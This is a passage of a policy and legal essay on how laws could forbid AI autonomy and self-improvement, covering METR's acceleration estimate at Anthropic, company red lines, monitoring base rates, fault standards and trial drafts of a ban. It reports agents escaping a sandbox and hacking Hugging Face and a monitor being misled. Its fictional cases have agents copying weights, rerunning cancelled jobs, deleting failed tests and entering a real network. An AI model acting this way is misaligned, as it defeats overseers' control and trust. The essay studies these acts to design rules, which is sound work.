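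METR then found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

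METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the initial jump in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

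METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best evidence anyone outside a laboratory has produced, but it has a serious defect as a legal test because nobody else can repeat it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible aim for anyone who fears a race. The public still has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

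METR is a fairly credible judge. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), although the companies it examines give it access and free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR itself noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not face that risk.

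A drafter also has to say *what* is going faster. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how far apart the possible answers are. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up methods two to three times then requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Cotra guesses that labour would have to speed up about 10 times today, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

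Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12, and Anthropic reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code output is a weak proxy for progress. One example, from the online discussion of Kwa's analysis of that figure, is a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. A law that applied once AI had made research "five times faster" would therefore apply to Anthropic on the figures for code and labour, but would be far from applying on METR's figure for capabilities.

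### Shares of research, shares of compute and a score for predicting text

The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, about 26%, more directly measures what an activity ban restricts. It can also rise for months before progress visibly accelerates, so it gives an earlier warning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that the hardest tasks will be automated as fast as the easier ones have been, and METR's results on judgment give some reason to doubt this.

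The measure is easy to game, though, because a company assigns the labels "leads" and "collaborates" to its own work, and a brief human comment halfway through a task could change the label. The share of work done without review is even easier to game, since the counting method alone can change it from 15% to 90%.

Companies can measure shares of compute when they want to. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Outsiders have less success, as when METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A cap like the one in Becker's bill would need inspectors whom a company cannot turn away.

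OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. They would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity. Anyone with the model and the same text gets the same score, and a company can calculate it during training. But a model that has seen the text before will get a misleadingly good score. OpenAI also left the threshold open, and nobody knows what level of text prediction makes a model able to run its own development.

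| Measurement | Latest value | Can outsiders repeat it? | How a company could game it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Yes, with access to the model | Keep its strongest model from the testers | Before wide use, if testers get the model in time |
| Speed-up of progress | 1.9 times at Anthropic, October 2026 | No, while most of the evidence is secret | Choose a favourable baseline or set of benchmarks | After months of faster progress |
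| Research led by AI | About 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Only with internal records | Relabel tasks as collaboration | As the share rises |
| Work without human review | No settled figure | Only with internal records | Count a glance as a review | After the work |
| Share of compute | No outside figure for Anthropic | Only with records of each job | Call research maintenance | Monthly, under Becker's bill |
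| Perplexity | OpenAI's own series of scores | Yes, with the model and the text | Train on the test text, or hold a model back | During training |

### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The large developers already have red lines of a kind for self-improvement, in voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Its lower level, "High", applies to a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Its upper level, "Critical", applies in either of two situations:

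- OpenAI has "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- A model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical for the first time. That classification was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement.

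Anthropic's equivalent is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, the company crosses the line when it sees or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. An earlier version used the average rate from 2018 to early 2024 instead. All else equal, a company whose progress varied from year to year would cross the line sooner with the average as the baseline.

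The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. The first is for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though the framework gives no number for "substantially". The second is for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's line has already produced conflicting verdicts. In August 2026, the company publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's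 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the line, while Cotra thought it had already crossed it.

These people mostly had the same facts and were arguing about whether a number was slightly above or below two, when the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Attribution adds another ambiguity. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate only to about 1.7. A company can tolerate this ambiguity in a voluntary policy, where crossing the line leads to more safeguards, but a prosecutor could not prove an offence with such a threshold.

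*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's line triggers too late. If "several months" means six, then research at five times the normal speed would produce 30 months' worth of progress in that time, which the post rounds up to three years. The calculation generously assumes that research jumps straight to five times its old speed and then stops accelerating. Waiting for a superhuman research scientist is also too late, because by then the company already has the system people were worried about.

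The post also criticizes OpenAI's framework for not defining what makes an improvement "generational", how to tell whether two steps are equivalent, or how many months "several" is. Even the best-measured trend, in the efficiency of early training, has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be hard to distinguish from noise.

OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the line. The safety document for GPT-5.5 reports that outside bodies examined biological risks, cybersecurity and whether the model hides its abilities, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

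OpenAI has not answered in the comments on the post. The company could reasonably say that requiring several months of acceleration keeps one lucky release from halting its work, but this does not justify leaving "several" undefined. One commenter objected that development should stop now, and the author replied that a line set in the future is more politically acceptable than one that applies today.

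The post proposes instead to halt when a model's time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference will accept. This threshold is much clearer than OpenAI's wording, but the measurement is still very uncertain. Two working months are about 334 hours. If horizons double every four months, slightly slower than the 3.5 months that the post assumes, successors to a model with a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would reach the threshold in about August 2027. Using the ends of METR's interval for that model, 55 and 8.5 hours, changes the date to January or December 2027. A legislature could tolerate an uncertainty of 11 months if it set the threshold early enough. The independent evaluator is the more valuable half of the proposal, since it would improve any of these thresholds.

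### What AI researchers think of red lines

Measurable lines also have a more basic difficulty, which came up when Field, Douglas and Krueger asked AI researchers about them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits, startups and other technology companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

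They still disagreed about red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far AI research has been automated. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes why they attract people who distrust the companies' judgement.

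The main objection is what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. As a forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The rule "no intelligence explosion" describes what people fear, but no inspector can check it. A limit on scores in a given set of programming tasks is easy to check, but a company could stay below it with a model that is mediocre at those tasks and excellent at designing its successor. METR found fast progress on well-specified tasks but poor results on judgment, which shows that the gap between what a test measures and the danger behind it exists in practice.

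Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one pointed out that even automatically optimising a computer program might count as self-improvement. Another thought that a threshold set at the time might look silly once AI had passed it harmlessly. AI leads a quarter of one company's research without catastrophe, which supports that prediction, but the same automation now seems to be doubling the pace of progress.

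The study describes the arguments well but is a poor guide to how common they are. The sample was not random, only 14% of those invited took part, and one person developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

The specification problem is most serious for rules about what AI might become. It matters less for the rules on conduct in the previous sections, because people fear the conduct itself, such as placing a model's weights on a stranger's server. A concrete test for that conduct closely matches the danger, so the inspector's difficulty is finding the few bad runs among all the others.

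### Ten prohibited runs in a million

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 1,000,000 runs in a month, and 10 of those runs break the law. An automated test checks the log of every run, catches 99% of the unlawful runs, and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

The test will flag about 10 prohibited runs (99% of 10) and about 10,000 permitted ones (1% of 999,990), so only about one flagged log in a thousand will show a breach. At ten minutes per log, an inspector working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to read one month's flagged logs, and would probably stop reading carefully well before finishing.

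False alarms far outnumber prohibited runs mainly because prohibited runs are so rare, more than because the test is inaccurate. Even a small error rate on lawful runs is enough to cause this. To cut the false alarms to 10, the test could wrongly flag only one lawful run in 100,000.

The inspector can do better by testing fewer runs. The scaffold's log records which files and machines each agent touched, so an ordinary program can pick out the runs that could have broken the rule. Suppose 50,000 runs, including all 10 prohibited ones, had access to training code, to the tests a model must pass, or to weights. Of these, only 2,000 changed a large model's training code, tests or weights, or put its weights on another machine, and those 2,000 include 9 of the 10 prohibited runs. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

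| Runs tested | Prohibited runs among them | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 9.9 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 with access | 10 | 9.9 | About 500 | 2% |
| 2,000 that made a listed change | 9 | 8.9 | About 20 | 31% |

With the narrowest selection, the inspector reads about 29 logs in five hours, and nearly a third of them contain a breach. This selection misses one of the ten prohibited runs, which might be an agent that spent the company's money without approval and without accessing a model. The drafter can cover such a run by adding a separate check of only the runs that made a payment.

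Running a second test on the flagged logs helps, but most of the remaining alarms would still be false. If another test with the same accuracy checked the 10,010 alarms from the full million, about 10 true and 100 false ones would remain, so one alarm in 11 would be real. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two AI monitors that read the same misleading explanation in a log may well both be fooled by it, as one of Anthropic's monitors was when Mythos 5 kept writing about a simulation.

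The selection has to use the scaffold's records, since an agent or employee could otherwise keep a run out of the sample by describing it as maintenance. It should also group runs that serve the same project. If the research manager splits the training of a successor into 500 small jobs, each job may look trivial even though together they produce a new model.

For some rules, the inspector needs no statistical test. If the law requires a signed case before anyone trains a model above a given size, a program can compare the list of training runs with the list of signed cases and flag every run without one. It would not flag the developer's test-suite run, which trained nothing, but it would flag the manager's successor on the day its training starts, unless that run has a signed case.

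## Setting fault, exceptions and a way to update the rule

An inspector who finds a training run without a signed case still has to decide whom to charge. The naive clause begins "No AI system shall", but an AI system can't pay a fine, go to prison or answer a summons, so the clause binds nobody until a legislature or a court decides which person it applies to.

### Who has to obey

Three parties can usually affect what an agent does. The provider (European law's term for the company that develops an AI system) trains the model or builds the scaffold. The deployer puts the agent into use and controls its permissions. The user gives it a task. In the test-suite run, the AI company is the provider, the developer's employer is the deployer and the developer is the user. The research manager's company is both provider and deployer.

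A law should hold responsible whoever could have prevented the forbidden act. If the provider were always liable, an office that had given its agent the password to every account would have no reason to take it back. If only users were liable, a programmer who left an agent working during a meeting could face charges over a flaw in software they had no way to inspect. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) points out that general-purpose models make liability harder to assign because more actors influence how a system performs. Senator Dick Durbin's liability bill, *S. 2937* (2025), covers developers and deployers in separate sections.

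The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further and sets separate tests of fault for providers and deployers. It added to the AI Act a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such content, or one that has inadequate safeguards and for which such content is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such content. An advertising agency that designs posters with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator once produces a forbidden image by accident.

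A drafter who copied these categories into a rule on AI autonomy would leave two gaps. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a ban addressed to deployers would not bind a hobbyist whose agent copied a model onto a stranger's server. And according to the German Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, "use" begins only after someone has placed a system on the market or put it into service. A laboratory could argue that a model it is still testing has reached neither stage, even while the model trains its successor.

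### How much fault to require

Under strict liability, a prosecutor must prove only that the forbidden act happened. Other standards also require a guilty state of mind. People act recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway, and knowingly if they are aware of the relevant facts. To act willfully, they usually must also know the conduct is unlawful.

Suppose a law bans self-copying without defining it, and a court decides that helper agents are copies. Suppose the law also bans letting an AI system enter other people's computers, and requires informed approval before an agent trains a successor.

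| Case | Strict liability | Reckless | Knowing | Willful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's agent started three helpers before the court ruled | Liable | Liable if the developer knew it might | Liable if the developer knew it would | Not liable |
| A laboratory's model entered a stranger's system because staff had misconfigured a test | Liable | Liable only if staff knew the network might be open | Not liable | Not liable |
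| The research manager approved a successor's training unread | Liable | Probably liable | Liable if the law treats avoiding the facts as knowing them | Liable only if the manager knew it was unlawful |

Adding "knowingly" gives the developer little protection, because it normally requires only knowledge of the facts, and a mistake about what the law means is rarely an excuse. Only a willfulness requirement reliably protects someone who honestly misread an unclear word.

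The choice of fault standard affects who is harmed by an unclear definition. Suppose a company could earn $300,000 by adding helper agents to a product, but its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will call them copies, and the fine would be $10 million. Under strict liability, the expected fine is $500,000, more than the feature would earn, so the company drops it and customers lose a feature that is probably lawful. Under a willfulness standard, the company can safely sell the feature. But a company whose agents really do copy themselves onto strangers' machines may also escape liability, at the public's expense, if no email shows that anyone there knew this was illegal.

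Under American export law, the government can impose civil fines without proving fault, but it must prove willfulness to send someone to prison. A rule on AI autonomy could work the same way, although a large enough civil fine can still ruin a small company.

The summary of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban does not mention fault. Its prison sentences would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, and it compares them with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American courts often read a knowledge requirement into criminal laws that don't mention one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a rifle's owner knew it could fire automatically, the feature that made it illegal to keep the rifle unregistered. By the same reasoning, a company that didn't know its model matched human performance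 might have a defence. That would give companies a reason not to test their models thoroughly, so a capability ban with a knowledge requirement also needs a duty to test.

Knowledge is an awkward basis for any rule on autonomy, because the more an agent does alone, the less anyone knows about it. The European test avoids this problem by relying on what the provider could have foreseen and which safeguards it had in place. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely, so the standard rises as the technology improves. However, the word "reproducible" would be a mistake in a rule on copying weights, because one copy on a stranger's server may be enough to do the harm, and a provider could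 argue that nobody can make the copying happen again.

### When a criminal law is too vague

The U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that a criminal law too vague to follow violates this guarantee and is void.

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) set out the usual test for whether a criminal law is too vague. A California law required people who wandered the streets to give a police officer "credible and reliable" identification on request. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years. The Supreme Court said a criminal law must be clear enough that "ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited", and must not encourage arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. It struck down the California law because each officer could decide what counted as credible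 and reliable.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, including crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court had tried four times to settle the provision's meaning before it struck the provision down as vague. The government argued that some crimes clearly qualified, but the Court held that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some cases. It also said that words like "substantial" are generally acceptable when a court applies them to what a defendant actually did.

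The naive clause would probably fail both parts of the *Kolender* test if it carried a prison sentence. The developer with the failing tests can't tell whether the law permits the job, since one honest inspector counts 27 breaches and another counts none. A literal reading also covers nearly every company that uses agents, so officials could prosecute whichever ones they disliked.

The government would reply that courts would rather narrow an unclear law than void it. A judge could adopt the lenient reading, which allows the test-suite run. But the judge would then have to decide what "own", "itself" and "approval" mean on the legislature's behalf, which a court may refuse to do. The lenient reading would also still let the research manager train one successor after another.

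A drafter could also attach civil penalties instead of prison. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation and in laws with civil penalties, and that requiring knowledge can make a law less vague. An American drafter therefore takes the greatest legal risk by combining prison sentences with broad language.

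### Exceptions, and how companies could abuse them

Exempting work done for certain purposes is the most natural way to protect ordinary work. The preamble to the European ban allows testers to generate even child sexual abuse material to check whether a system complies, where national law permits it. A rule on AI autonomy would similarly have to let safety researchers test whether a model tries to copy itself. But almost any work on a model can pass as safety research. The research manager could call the unmonitored successor an experiment on what happens without monitoring. This is harder to do if the company has to file its purpose before the run starts, because an inspector can then compare what the team did with what it planned.

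Exceptions based on size spare small companies paperwork, but size is a poor guide to danger once a small company can download a powerful model. Large companies can also arrange to fall below a size threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds depend partly on the revenue a company earns from its systems, so a laboratory that used its best model only to build the next one might fall below them. The AI Act keeps its ban in place for small and medium-sized companies but lowers the maximum fine. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €7 billion.

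"Sandbox" can mean a sealed computer environment or a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules. An expiry date would stop a company from abusing a supervised trial by keeping a profitable product in it for years. A sealed environment may fail to contain the AI agents in it. Axios describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. If the law exempted whatever a company called a sandbox, it would have exempted that attack. The exemption should cover only acts whose effects stay inside the environment, and the company should have to test the isolation before relying on it.

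A licence lets a regulator judge cases that no drafter foresaw, but companies can lobby the regulator. Large companies can afford to apply, and a regulator that deals with the same few applicants every month may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Governments may also want to be lenient. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, predicts that governments and AI companies will cite national security and the race with China to pass off superficial human oversight as sufficient. Publishing the reasons for each licence and giving it a fixed expiry date would make favouritism easier to see. But officials should not be able to waive a red line, so no licence should be available for the worst acts.

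### Updating a ban by publishing examples

Export officials settle doubtful cases one at a time by ruling on particular products. For the AI Act's original eight bans, the European Commission instead published examples of what the bans do and do not cover. It released these in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

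One of the bans covers AI systems that infer workers' emotions. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that it applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning physical or behavioural traits. It therefore forbids a system that infers an employee's mood from the way they type, but not one that uses only the words.

The guidelines give a pair of examples from a call centre. According to the law firm Wiggin, the company may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions unless it does so solely to train them and keeps the results from the human resources staff who assess and promote people. The cameras and software can be identical in both cases, so the legal difference lies in the purpose and in who sees the results. A similar pair for AI agents might contrast a helper that ends with its task with a copy of the model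 that remains on an idle company machine.

These examples are much easier to apply than the statute, but relying on them is less safe. The AI Act's exception covers only medical and safety reasons and does not mention staff training. A court could therefore decide that the Commission was too generous, and a call centre that had followed its advice would have broken the law. A drafter can protect such a business by stating in the statute that nobody faces a penalty for conduct that official guidance permitted at the time.

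The AI Act's bans have changed since 2025, mostly through legislation. The Act requires the Commission to review its list of prohibitions every year. A Portuguese government page, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, reports that the review found a possible gap around intimate images and child abuse material. A political agreement to fill that gap already existed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the new ban to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026. It also says the final text describes what triggers the ban in more detail than either the Council or Parliament had proposed. The ban began to apply on 2 December, about nine months after the Council took its position, whereas the Wassenaar repair took from 2013 to 2022.

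The guidance was late again, with the Commission publishing only a draft on the day the new ban took effect. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says it will complement the 2025 guidelines, not replace them. Companies therefore face fines under the ban before the official guidance is final. A better law would delay each prohibition until, say, 90 days after the final examples appear, and would set a deadline for publishing them so that an agency can't postpone the ban by doing nothing.

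American agencies have less power to fix a definition in this way. Cavello and colleagues explain that, since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress can still let an agency define a term, but the statute must expressly grant that authority, and courts will check that the agency stays within it. Their conclusion that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies therefore goes a little too far.

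### How much overbreadth to accept

Supporters of broad bans argue that failing to prevent a catastrophe would do far more harm than losing any number of products. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the aim as stopping the construction of "machines humans cannot control". To use invented figures, if a broad ban destroyed $200 billion worth of products a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the ban would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. For anyone who thinks human extinction is possible, $100 trillion is far too low an estimate.

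At the London meeting, a proposed outright ban on AI systems updating their own weights in real time gained notable support among the experts, though not consensus. Read literally, it would cover a spam filter that learns from each message.

Opponents answer that a ban prevents nothing if people get around it. In the example above, if evasion removed nine-tenths of the effect, a ban would have to aim for a reduction of 2 percentage points to achieve one of 0.2. Participants at the same London meeting warned that capable models might evade the rules by finding back doors or persuading people to get them what the rules denied. They also thought any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train other AI systems. AI researchers are similarly split over red lines.

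Rules can also strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a draft federal statute that the patchwork of state and local rules on AI developers chills innovation and impedes competition, particularly for start-ups and open-source projects. If only the largest laboratories can afford to comply, they may come to like a rule they once opposed. Ball's draft would keep state authority over how people use AI, along with general laws on crime, contracts and consumer protection. His argument concerns state rules and would be weaker against a single national ban.

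In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Finland objected to new prohibitions partly on the grounds that they would reduce predictability and could delay the rest of the law.

Opponents also expect courts to strike down broad bans, and a Minnesota case gives this some support. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the state forbade website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists xAI's legal theory as overbreadth. In American free-speech law, a statute is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, and it can fail for this reason even if its wording is clear.

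A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order is therefore little guide to how a ban on AI autonomy would fare. Images are also more obviously speech than copying weights to a server, although American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

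Supporters can reply that a narrow law can also fail, because a company can claim any of its exceptions. The research manager would search the list of releases for one that fits. Supporters can also point out that people evade laws against fraud, and that this is not a reason to legalize it.

Members of Congress who prefer general duties would avoid much of this argument by requiring companies to keep control of their systems instead of forbidding autonomy. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty on the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order that a system that can cause catastrophic harm be slowed or shut down. This duty can be written without defining a goal or a copy, and the test-suite run would clearly not violate it.

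Supporters of bans respond that a shutdown order may come too late, since it would not stop an AI copy that has already escaped. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supports the kill-switch bill but says "more work is needed" on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

The supporters' calculation is sound for acts that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify banning everything else. Forbidding the 12 plan items in the test-suite run would remove no risk. The false alarms would take up inspectors' time, and the vague wording would give a court a reason to void the clause. A ban on agents switching off their own logs can be more overbroad because it would hardly interfere with ordinary work. A drafter who expects a lawsuit should put each prohibition in its own clause and add a provision that keeps the others in force if a court strikes one down.

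## A worked clause tested on twelve cases

A drafter can see what each drafting technique adds by writing the prohibition three times and testing every version on the same cases. The drafts here are illustrations that no legislature has considered, and lawyers would have to fit any real version to the rest of a country's law.

Six of the cases are ordinary work that the law should allow, and the other six, called targets, are conduct that it should forbid. The facts are fictional, though the break-in resembles the incidents in Anthropic's security exercises. The last column gives the number of commands the AI system issues without a person's approval.

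| Case | Facts | Unapproved commands |
|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary* | | |
| 12-item plan | The coding agent writes its plan for the failing tests, one item at a time. | 12 |
| Three helpers | Helper agents investigate the failures. One opens a public web page about an error message. | 150 |
| Instruction file | The agent reads its own instruction file and adds the note about the test database. | 2 |
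| Settings search | Overnight, an agent tries 300 combinations of training settings for a small spam filter, choosing each in the light of earlier results. | 300 |
| Compiler | A compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, compiles its own next version. It uses a small trained model to decide which code to speed up. | 0 |
| Growing service | As customers arrive, an ordinary program loads a model's weights onto 120 more machines, within a limit of 500 that an engineer set. | 0 |
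| *Target* | | |
| Nightly retraining | A company has an agent retrain its own model every night and put the new version into service. Nobody reviews the result. | 30 |
| Escaped weights | To keep a job running, an agent copies its model's weights to a stranger's server. Staff silence the alarm without reading it. | 1 |
| Cancelled job | A developer cancels a job, and the agent rents 20 machines to finish it anyway. The same thing happened last week, and the company changed nothing. | 20 |
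| Successor's tests | To get a successor ready by Friday, an agent deletes four tests that it failed. The head of the team notices and says nothing. | 1 |
| Unread approvals | The research manager approves 400 changes to a successor's training code in an hour, without reading them. | 0 |
| Break-in | In a security exercise, an agent has orders to break into a fictional company's machine. It breaks into a real company's. Staff believed the network was sealed. | 2,000 |

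An inspector judges each case separately. Each ordinary case that a draft forbids counts as overbreadth, and each target case it allows counts as a gap.

### Draft one: the naive clause

> No AI system shall set its own goals, modify itself or act without human approval.

Read literally, this clause forbids all six ordinary cases. The plan sets goals. The agent that edits its instruction file modifies itself. So does the compiler, and because the clause doesn't define "AI system", a strict inspector can apply the term to any program with a trained model inside. The helpers, the settings search and the growing service all act without anyone approving each step.

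The draft also forbids five of the six targets, since nobody approved them. It allows the sixth, the unread approvals, because the clause requires only a human's approval, which the manager gave after spending nine seconds on each change. In total, the draft is overbroad in six cases and has one gap. It also doesn't specify who should be punished.

"Without human approval" is also ambiguous. It could apply to all three verbs or only to "act", so an inspector can't tell whether an approved self-modification is legal. If the opening request counts as approval, the draft doesn't ban any legitimate cases, but it misses five that it should ban. Only the cancelled job would still be illegal, because the developer had withdrawn the request.

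### Draft two: a numerical threshold

> No AI system built on a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train shall issue more than 100 commands in a row without human approval. Commands from agents that it starts count towards the total.

"Commands" replaces "act" because the scaffold can count commands. The training threshold leaves out the compiler's small model. The second sentence stops an agent from starting ten helpers that issue 99 commands each.

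A numerical limit has to specify what an inspector counts and where the count stops. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". Without the limit on volume, an official could count computers in different cities as one machine.

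The second draft measures training in computing operations because prices change. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) uses the prevailing cloud price to calculate whether training meets its $100 million threshold. If that price halves, a training run that would have cost $150 million costs $75 million, so an equally capable new model would not be covered.

Draft two is overbroad in two of the twelve cases and leaves gaps in five. It forbids the helpers, which issue 150 commands between them, and the settings search, which takes 300. If the agent had written one script to run the same 300 trials, it would have issued a single command, and the draft would have allowed the search.

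Draft two's gaps are worse. It permits copying the weights to a stranger's server and deleting the successor's tests, because each takes only one command. It also permits renting the machines, which takes 20 commands, and the nightly retraining, which takes 30. The 400 changes never come near the limit because each of the manager's approvals restarts the count. Draft two forbids the break-in only because it took 2,000 commands, and would have permitted it if the agent had got in after 50.

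No command limit brings the draft below five errors, because some of the most harmful acts are among the shortest. A limit of 300 forbids no ordinary cases but leaves all five gaps. A limit of 12 leaves three gaps and still forbids the helpers and the settings search. A limit of zero, which requires a person to approve every command, leaves one gap but forbids four ordinary cases.

### Draft three: catch and release

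> (a) An operator must not knowingly let an AI system:
>
> 1. change a large model's weights, training process, tests or scaffold, or put a changed model into service;
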